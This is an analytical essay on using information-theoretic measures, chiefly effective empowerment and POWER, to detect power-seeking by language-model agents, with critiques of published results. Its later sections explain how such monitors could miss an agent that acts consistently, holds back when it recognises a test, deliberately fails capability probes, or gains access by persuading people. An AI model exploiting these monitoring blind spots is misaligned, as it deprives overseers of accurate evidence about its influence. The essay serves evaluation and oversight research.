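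Estimation is easier when the dependence is simple, even if the data look complicated. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of points with 500 coordinates each that shared 4 bits of information through ten hidden variables. They recovered the 4 bits from only 256 pairs. When they spread the same 4 bits over 500 hidden variables, about 100,000 pairs weren't enough, because each variable carried only 0.008 bits. When ten hidden variables carried 8 bits, the InfoNCE estimate stopped at 7 bits because the batches had 128 pairs, and SMILE's estimates were far too high when it had plenty of data.

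This suggests that an evaluator can measure whether an agent's reports depend on the package's shelf, since the shelf is one simple feature behind all the different wordings. Measurement is less likely to succeed if an agent's influence consists of many weak tendencies spread over a long document.

Abdelaleem and colleagues also give a procedure for detecting failed estimates. The evaluator splits the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeats the estimate on each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, the evaluator can extend the line to predict the estimate for an unlimited amount of data. If it doesn't, they advise reporting that the estimate failed.

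An evaluator can also check an estimator on texts whose mutual information is known. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) describes tests that pair images or texts from the same class. If there are eight equally common classes and the members of a pair share nothing but their class, the mutual information is 3 bits. An evaluator could build a similar test for the shelves by having a language model write hundreds of differently worded reports about each one.

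### A lower bound from a classifier

If a single estimate of the KL divergence isn't reliable, an evaluator can still find upper and lower bounds. Computing the divergence on any summary of the outcomes gives a lower bound, because merging outcomes never raises it. The summary can be a classifier's prediction of whether the system or the baseline produced an outcome.

Suppose an agent and a weaker model each take 50 steps to edit a shop's website. The evaluator trains a classifier on some of the finished sites and tests it on 200 new ones from each policy. It attributes 180 of the agent's sites to the agent, and 10 of the weaker model's. The estimated divergence of the verdicts is

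0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.95) = 3.4 bits

After allowing for chance in both rates, as in the small evaluation of the previous section, the lower bound is 2.2 bits with roughly 95% confidence. A bad classifier still gives a valid bound, only a weaker one. But the evaluator must test the classifier on new sites, because a large network can memorise its training examples and so appear to distinguish two identical agents.

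A classifier's accuracy can also give a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose users give one of two instructions equally often, and a classifier can tell from the finished website which one it was with 95% accuracy. The site then carries at least 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits about the instruction, where 0.29 is the entropy of an event with a probability of 5%. Foresti and colleagues applied this formula to a trained classifier's accuracy to get a reference value for checking INFO-SEDD's estimates on human and worm DNA.

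A classifier that outputs probabilities can give a tighter bound, since its log-odds can serve as the score f in the Donsker–Varadhan formula. McAllester and Stratos's limit still applies to all these bounds, so 200 baseline runs can rarely prove more than about 7.6 bits.

The classifier may rely on something trivial, such as the agent's name on every page. An evaluator who cares about prices can instead use a summary such as whether the site charges more than before. This gives an equally valid bound and is easier to interpret.

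### An upper bound from the actions

The upper bound uses the probabilities of the actions and needs no model of the environment. Let h_t stand for everything that has happened before the policy chooses its action a_t, and x_t for what the environment shows at step t. The probability of a whole run under the tested policy π is

p(run) = p(x₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · p(x₂ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · p(x₃ | h₂, a₂) · …

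Under the baseline policy π₀, the formula is the same except that π₀ replaces π. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio:

log₂ [p(run) / q(run)] = Σ log₂ [π(a_t | h_t) / π₀(a_t | h_t)]

Averaging over the system's own runs gives the KL divergence between the two distributions of runs:

KL(runs) = average under π of Σ KL(π(· | h_t) ‖ π₀(· | h_t))

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves this identity for conversations with several turns, and *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it to train agents. The finished website is one part of what happens in a run, so merging all the runs that lead to the same website gives

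KL(outcomes) ≤ KL(runs)

To calculate the bound, the evaluator records the system's runs and finds the probability the baseline would have given each action in the same situation. This takes no extra runs if both policies are language models with the same vocabulary and the evaluator can read their probabilities. The evaluator can add up the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities for each word the system wrote, but the result varies a lot and can be negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, instead calculate the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each word and add up these values. They prove that this estimate is also right on average and never varies more than the simple one.

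Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the evaluator counts the reasoning as part of the action, the bound still holds, but it also includes differences in reasoning that don't change the action. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a similar case, where a policy produces each action through a series of intermediate steps. The total divergence equals the divergence of the executed actions plus two non-negative terms, one for the states and one for the intermediate steps. Including more of the process can therefore loosen the bound but cannot tighten it.

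The bound also loosens as runs get longer. Suppose that at each step the agent can word the same command in two ways. It uses the first wording 75.7% of the time, while the baseline uses each half the time. The divergence is 0.2 bits per step, which adds up to 10 bits over 50 steps and 40 bits over 200. Within a 10-bit bound, the agent could make certain an outcome that had a 1 in 1,024 chance under the baseline, and within a 40-bit bound, one that had a chance of about one in a trillion. Yet both policies issue the same commands and produce identical websites.

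If the agent that edits the shop's website also differs from the weaker model by 0.2 bits per step, the divergence between their finished sites is between about 2.2 and 10 bits. The evaluator can narrow this range by treating commands with the same effect as one action, or by finding a better classifier.

The upper bound is most useful when it is small. Suppose a company updates its agent, and the new version differs from the old one by 0.0001 bits per step. Over 50 steps, the total is 0.005 bits, so by Pinsker's inequality the update changes the probability of any outcome by at most 4.2 percentage points. This limit applies even to outcomes that nobody recorded, which a comparison of finished websites could not guarantee.

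### What an embedding keeps

Many estimators work on an embedding of the text, a list of numbers that a pretrained model (the encoder) assigns to it. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which solves the problem that one state can be described in many ways. In their benchmark, Foresti and colleagues ran MINE on raw images of handwritten digits. It was wrong by up to 0.6 bits when the images in a pair showed the same digit, and by up to 3.3 bits when their brightness levels were related. It failed completely on raw colour photographs, but when they first reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, its error was at most 0.03 bits.

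An estimator with a few hundred runs can't detect small differences between embeddings, so it misses differences between texts that the encoder places close together. This happens even though different texts almost always get at least slightly different embeddings, which means that in principle no information need be lost. Suppose an agent pays a customer £1,000 in 7 runs out of 8 and £100 in the rest, while the baseline pays £1,000 in only 1 run out of 8 and £100 in the rest. The divergence is 2.11 bits, but the two confirmation pages differ only in the amount and may have almost the same embedding. The estimate could then be close to zero.

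Now suppose the agent always writes formally, while the baseline does so half the time. An encoder that captures only tone would give a score of 1 bit, and one that captures only amounts would give 2.11 bits. An evaluator therefore can't compare two agents scored with different encoders. An evaluator who tries several encoders and reports the highest score also needs to confirm that score on new runs.

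Song and colleagues found that a compact encoder sometimes gave the most accurate estimates, so a larger one isn't necessarily better. Adjusting the encoder slightly to the task helped, but retraining much or all of it could make training collapse.

The encoder also affects how many runs an evaluator needs. Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated the information that pairs of noisy photographs shared about their subject. The estimate settled quickly with a pretrained image model, but was still improving at around 100,000 pairs with a network trained from scratch. They also warn that compressing two variables separately can discard information they share. For example, summaries of an instruction and the finished website might both omit the customer's name, which may be the only detail showing that the agent followed the instruction.

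For files and web pages, an evaluator can avoid some of these losses by extracting exact values, such as amounts, recipients and permissions, and embedding only the remaining text.

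## What have measurements on language-model agents found?

Song and colleagues recorded language models playing games, browsing websites and handling customer requests, and used a method called EELMA to estimate how much each action influenced what came later. According to the project page, *EELMA* (2025), they were originally worried that agents might seek power while nobody could measure how much they had. The published paper presents the EELMA score mainly as a stand-in for general ability.

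Effective empowerment measures the influence an agent has under the policy it actually follows, whereas empowerment is the most it could have by choosing its actions freely. An action a in state s scores

KL(p(later state | s, a) ‖ p(later state | s))

The score compares the distribution of later states following this action with the average distribution over all the actions the agent might take in the same state. Averaging the score over the states and actions that occur gives effective empowerment. The delay before the later state is random, with longer delays less likely. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an average delay of nine steps. A network trained with InfoNCE estimates the score from records of runs, so the evaluator needs only those records and no list of goals.

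### Two games with known answers

Song and colleagues first tested the method on games small enough to check by counting. In the grid, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a random square on a 5 by 5 board with boxes in the way. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to rearrange four disks on three rods, which allow 81 arrangements. The method put the states in nearly the same order as counting did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.)

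The scores also made sense. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest. Illegal moves, which change nothing, scored lower than legal ones.

When the models could not write out their reasoning before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the models see their last three responses raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Rewards mostly moved in the same direction.

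In a less favourable result from the paper's appendix, the average estimate for the reworded descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi was 0.025 bits, while the true value was 0.295. This difference of 0.27 bits is hard to reconcile with the typical error of 0.13 bits that the paper reports for these descriptions.

### Websites and customer service

WebArena is a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of the sites. They compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on GitLab (for managing code), a copy of Reddit, and a shop's administration pages. They found no clear relationship on the fourth site, the shop itself.

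These correlations come from only four models. Four untied pairs can only give rank correlations of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, so the published figures presumably count repeated estimates for the same model separately. The table gives the success rate and effective empowerment for the three models whose full results the paper lists.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
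| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shop | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest score everywhere, but the highest success rate only on GitLab. On Reddit, o3 succeeded most often but scored lowest. It took about 20 steps per success, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, so its discounted reward was lower. The score seems to depend on speed at least as much as on success.

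Song and colleagues suggest that difficulty reasoning about prices, not difficulty navigating the site, held the models back in the shop. A simpler possibility is that the three models were equally able there, so the score had no difference in ability to reflect. They succeeded 29, 24 and 28 times in 187 attempts each, and chance could easily produce differences of that size between equally able models.

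Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site lowers the correlation to 0.39. If the score and the reward were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. Simpler measures had weaker correlations, such as 0.16 for the variety of pages visited.

Qwen's score on the Reddit test site was high relative to its poor results. In 43 of its 106 runs there, it left the test site, mostly for the real Reddit, and the variety of outside pages it visited raised its score.

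On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on the airline tasks, in the same order as their rewards. On the retail tasks, the smaller models scored higher because they invented many invalid commands, and the method counted the different error messages these produced as different later states. An evaluator could probably avoid this by recording the shop's database instead of the messages, since an invalid command usually leaves the database unchanged.

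The airline result is also weaker than it looks. The three models passed 14 to 17 of the 50 tasks (28% to 34%). *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an idle agent passes 38%, more than any of the three. Some stronger models also score below the idle agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 30% for GPT-5, but 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. On the retail tasks, the Qwen models passed 3% to 7%, about the same as the idle agent's 6%. GPT-4o had already passed about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark.

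Across both kinds of task, the correlation between score and reward was 0.71. With six points, a correlation at least this strong would again occur by chance about one time in seven.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no replications on newer ones. None of the three models in the table succeeded on more than 18% of the tasks on any site. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the score behaves for agents that usually succeed.

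### A baseline inside the agent

Effective empowerment compares each action with the agent's own other actions in the same state, without an outside baseline, so an agent whose action is fixed by the state always scores zero. In the shelf example, the state can include the package's location, and the later state can be where the agent goes.

| Policy | Information about the package's shelf | Effective empowerment |
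|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0 | 3 bits |
| Sighted, errors spread evenly | 2.11 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Never errs | 3 bits | 0 |
| Always goes to shelf 1 | 0 | 0 |

Effective empowerment falls as the agent gets better at finding the package, from the highest score for the random chooser to zero for the perfect agent. In the first three rows, the two columns add up to 3 bits, the entropy of the agent's choices. Information about the shelf is the part of that entropy explained by the state, and effective empowerment is the rest.

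Better models often scored higher because Song and colleagues gave the models many different goals and left those goals out of the data that the estimator used. Suppose each of the eight shelves holds a different package, and a customer orders one at random. The agent knows the order, but the evaluator's records don't include it. The perfect agent now goes to different shelves in different runs even though the recorded state is the same, so it scores 3 bits. If the evaluator adds the order to the recorded state, the score drops back to zero.

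The random chooser still gets 3 bits for going to a shelf, so varied goals alone don't separate it from the perfect agent, but tasks with several steps do. Suppose each agent first calls out a shelf number that nobody hears, and then goes to a shelf. The perfect agent calls out the number of the shelf it is about to visit, so the call predicts where it will go and gets 3 bits. The random chooser draws a new number for each step, so its call doesn't predict where it will go and gets 0 bits.

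But the perfect agent's call has no effect. The call predicts the destination because both depend on the order. The score therefore mixes what an action causes with what it reveals about the agent's plans. To separate them, an evaluator could copy the environment at a given step, force the agent to take a randomly chosen action, and let it continue. Forcing a different call wouldn't change where the perfect agent goes, unless the wrong call confused it.

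The paper's theoretical argument also depends on hidden goals. It adapts a theorem by Vivek Myers and colleagues:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment, and J is the average reward over randomly drawn goals plus a bonus for random behaviour. β measures how strongly the agent favours actions with higher expected reward, and e is about 2.718. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over the states, that the agent can reach every state, and that the agent's mistakes follow a particular formula. It also concerns the very distant future, where an early action no longer affects the state and helps predict it only by revealing the goal.

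Rearranging the theorem gives a guaranteed reward of at least e√E/β. If two agents have the same score but one has twice the other's β, the more rational agent is guaranteed half as much reward. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent with a higher score is more capable.

Language models' actions also vary by chance, because the models pick words at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared runs that started from the same prompt. For one coding agent, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token (a word or part of a word). With the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness, half had still diverged by the 56th token.

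In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three newer models attempted 200 customer-service tasks 50 times each. Each model succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 94 and 123 of the tasks. An evaluator could estimate effective empowerment from repeated runs with the same goal, which would show how much of the score comes from varied goals and how much from chance.

### Comparisons with an outside policy

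Few evaluations compare an agent with a random or blind policy. In 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, surveyed ways of measuring their ability. The survey covers an agent's score at a given cost and comparisons with what people achieve for the same time or money, but no random or blind baseline. Evaluations that include such a baseline usually report success rates or wins instead of a divergence.

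*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on improving a solution over several attempts, with feedback after each one. In the baseline, which the paper calls "blind" trials, the same model produced solutions without access to its earlier attempts or the feedback. This is close to a blind policy, but the model was still given the task, so the comparison isolates what the feedback contributes.

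With 20 attempts, GPT-4o beat its blind version on 18 of 20 machine-learning tasks. If feedback made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 comparisons. On ten hard combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, GPT-4o beat its blind version on only four. The feedback on these problems often indicates only that a solution is invalid, not how to change it.

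Two small Qwen models beat their blind versions on just 6 of the 20 machine-learning tasks, and their results averaged 0.63 times those of the blind versions. Feedback may have confused them, though chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 14 about 12% of the time. Several larger models won 14 tasks and lost 6, which is equally weak evidence that feedback helped them.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents choose between acting on what they know and sending a costly query. The study includes a random policy that picks only valid actions as a baseline. This policy sent a query in 53% of cases but obtained usable information in only 9%. Without the baseline, an evaluator might take frequent queries as a sign that an agent was looking for information.

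A comparison with a weaker model can use probabilities as well as results. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared agents before and after training on multi-step tasks. They summed the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities for everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning. On the trained agent's successful runs, the total reached about 228, or about 330 bits if the logarithms are natural. The average of this sum over all the trained agent's runs would be an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models' outcomes.

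The bound would be extremely loose. On two other tasks, Zhu and colleagues started the agents from a state where somebody had just made a mistake. The trained agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on one task and 38.5% on the other, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the original model. The KL divergences between these success rates are only 0.05 and 0.09 bits.

The result on the original model's own successful runs is another reason to distrust the 228. The sum of log-ratios on those runs was 26, so the trained model assigned them a higher probability than the original model did. If the runs had been sampled from the original model's stated probabilities, the average over successes couldn't exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's success rate to the original's. That limit would be 4.6 even if training had raised success from 1% to 100%. The software that produced the runs therefore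 probably used different settings from the calculation, such as a lower temperature.

The experiment with mistakes tests steering more directly because it measures how the agent responds to a disturbance. In ordinary states, the trained agent chose a better action than the original agent in only 43% to 47% of cases. After a mistake, it did so in about two thirds of cases, so its advantage was mostly in recovering from mistakes.

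Agents that recover from their mistakes tend to have lower effective empowerment. If an agent will reach its goal whatever it does now, its current action doesn't affect where it ends up. Among agents with the same goal, the most persistent would therefore score lowest.

### The log-in test

Song and colleagues make their strongest case for safety with an experiment on passwords. WebArena normally logs agents in automatically, but they switched this off for the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, and in none of 20 when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

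Valid entries scored 0.268 bits on average and invalid ones −0.094 bits. The task gave no reward for logging in, and the method had no built-in information that passwords matter. Song and colleagues conclude that effective empowerment could help evaluators detect an agent taking control of a system, without having to list every way of doing so in advance.

The experiment supports this only in part. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112 bits) but not for usernames, where the agent made only 22 invalid entries. True scores can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid entries were too low by at least 0.09 bits, a third of the average score for valid entries. The test also compared valid log-ins only with failed ones, so it doesn't show how many ordinary clicks score just as high, which anyone using the score for monitoring would need to know.

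The agent wasn't doing anything forbidden either. The standard instructions include the address of the page with the passwords, and it needed to log in to do its job.

A more serious problem follows from the formula. The average future in a state includes the future after action a, weighted by how often the agent takes that action. No later state can therefore be more than 1/π(a | s) times as likely after a as it is on average, so

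score of action a ≤ log₂ [1 / π(a | s)]

An action the agent takes 90% of the time scores at most 0.15 bits, and one it always takes scores zero. GPT-4o's valid passwords stood out partly because 265 of its 509 password entries were wrong. A monitor would detect nothing if an agent got the password right every time, even though that agent is more likely to gain access.

An outside baseline doesn't have this problem. Suppose GPT-4o-mini is the baseline for GPT-4o, and the outcome is whether the agent logs in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs and GPT-4o-mini in none of 182, which implies a KL divergence of at least 2.9 bits, with 95% confidence. This bound would be higher if GPT-4o had never failed. But with this method, the evaluator has to know beforehand that logging in is the outcome to record.

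### What high and low scores mean for safety

A high score is a reason to look at what the agent did, but it can come from harmless noise, such as the small models' invalid commands on τ-bench, which had no consequences. Qwen's departures from the test site were irrelevant to its tasks and made the score a worse measure of ability, but they are useful evidence for an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent stays where it should. The score can't distinguish these two cases, so someone has to read the records.

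A high score also doesn't show what an agent's motives are. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. An agent may therefore collect passwords whether its goal is harmless or dangerous.

Influence through other people is easy to miss. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence on what others believe, decide and do. If an agent persuaded a manager to approve its access to a bank account next week, its records would contain only a friendly conversation. Persuasion can also happen without conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can give others true or false beliefs by planning and acting.

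The evaluator may also want to know how much influence people keep, because an agent that makes every decision for its user could score high while the user's empowerment falls. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* proposes training assistants to increase the user's empowerment, partly because an assistant should hand back control when an important decision comes up.

Decisive acts can take very few bits, as the example of the password and the million-bit message suggested. Suppose that in a certain state an agent sends away all of a company's money once in 100 runs, and otherwise leaves it alone. This adds 0.08 bits to the average for that state, while an agent that picks one of eight page layouts at random gets 3 bits. Evaluators should look at individual actions as well as averages, since the payment itself can score up to 6.6 bits. But if the agent sends the money every time, the payment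 scores 0 bits.

A low score is even harder to interpret, because it describes only what the agent did under test. An agent will score low if it recognises the test and holds back, regardless of what it could do elsewhere. It will also score low if it is too weak to affect anything, or if it is very capable but does the same thing in the same situation every time.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal in a complex world. Under the paper's conditions, a policy that has no information about the world or people's preferences is useless but safe. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over. The danger comes from an agent that knows how the world works and uses that knowledge to pursue the wrong goal.

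If that is right, good evidence that a system can't do much better than an uninformed policy would be reassuring, at least about this kind of catastrophe, though random actions can still do other harm, such as deleting files. Effective empowerment can't provide that evidence, because it gives the random chooser 3 bits and the perfect agent zero. Comparing the system with an uninformed policy could provide it, but only if the system was trying to do well.

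### What an agent could do

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* measures what an agent could achieve from a given state, instead of what it does there. The quantity, written POWER, is an average over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = average over reward functions R of [(1 − γ)/γ] · [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from state s onwards, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

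Suppose the agent can move from s to any of k states and stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the state with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected maximum of k such numbers, which is k/(k + 1). A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, a choice between two states gives 2/3, and the eight shelves give 8/9. Empowerment in the same three cases is 0, 1 and 3 bits.

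The log-in example shows most clearly how POWER differs from effective empowerment. Suppose an agent can reach four pages before logging in and 40 afterwards, and can stay on any of them. Logging in raises its POWER from 0.80 to 0.98, whether it logs in once in 100 runs or every time. The paper defines one action as seeking more power than another if it leads on average to states with more POWER. A monitor based on this definition would notice an agent that always enters the correct password.

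POWER depends on which goals the average covers. If every goal were to stay in the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER possible. An evaluator must therefore choose a distribution over goals, as with the goal-directedness scores that average over reward functions. POWER is also a property of a state, not a policy, so two agents with the same available actions have the same POWER in the same state, even if only one of them knows what to do there.

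An evaluator could estimate what a particular agent can achieve on a real website, even though nobody can calculate the best policy there for every goal. The evaluator would copy the environment just before and just after the log-in, give the agent the same 100 varied goals from each starting point, and compare the success rates. If the agent achieves 10 of the goals before and 60 after, the log-in gave it a great deal of power, at least over goals like these. Each success rate is a lower bound on what the agent could do, because it may not have tried its best. Better instructions, more time or further training might raise the bound, but an agent can keep it low by deliberately failing at some of the goals.
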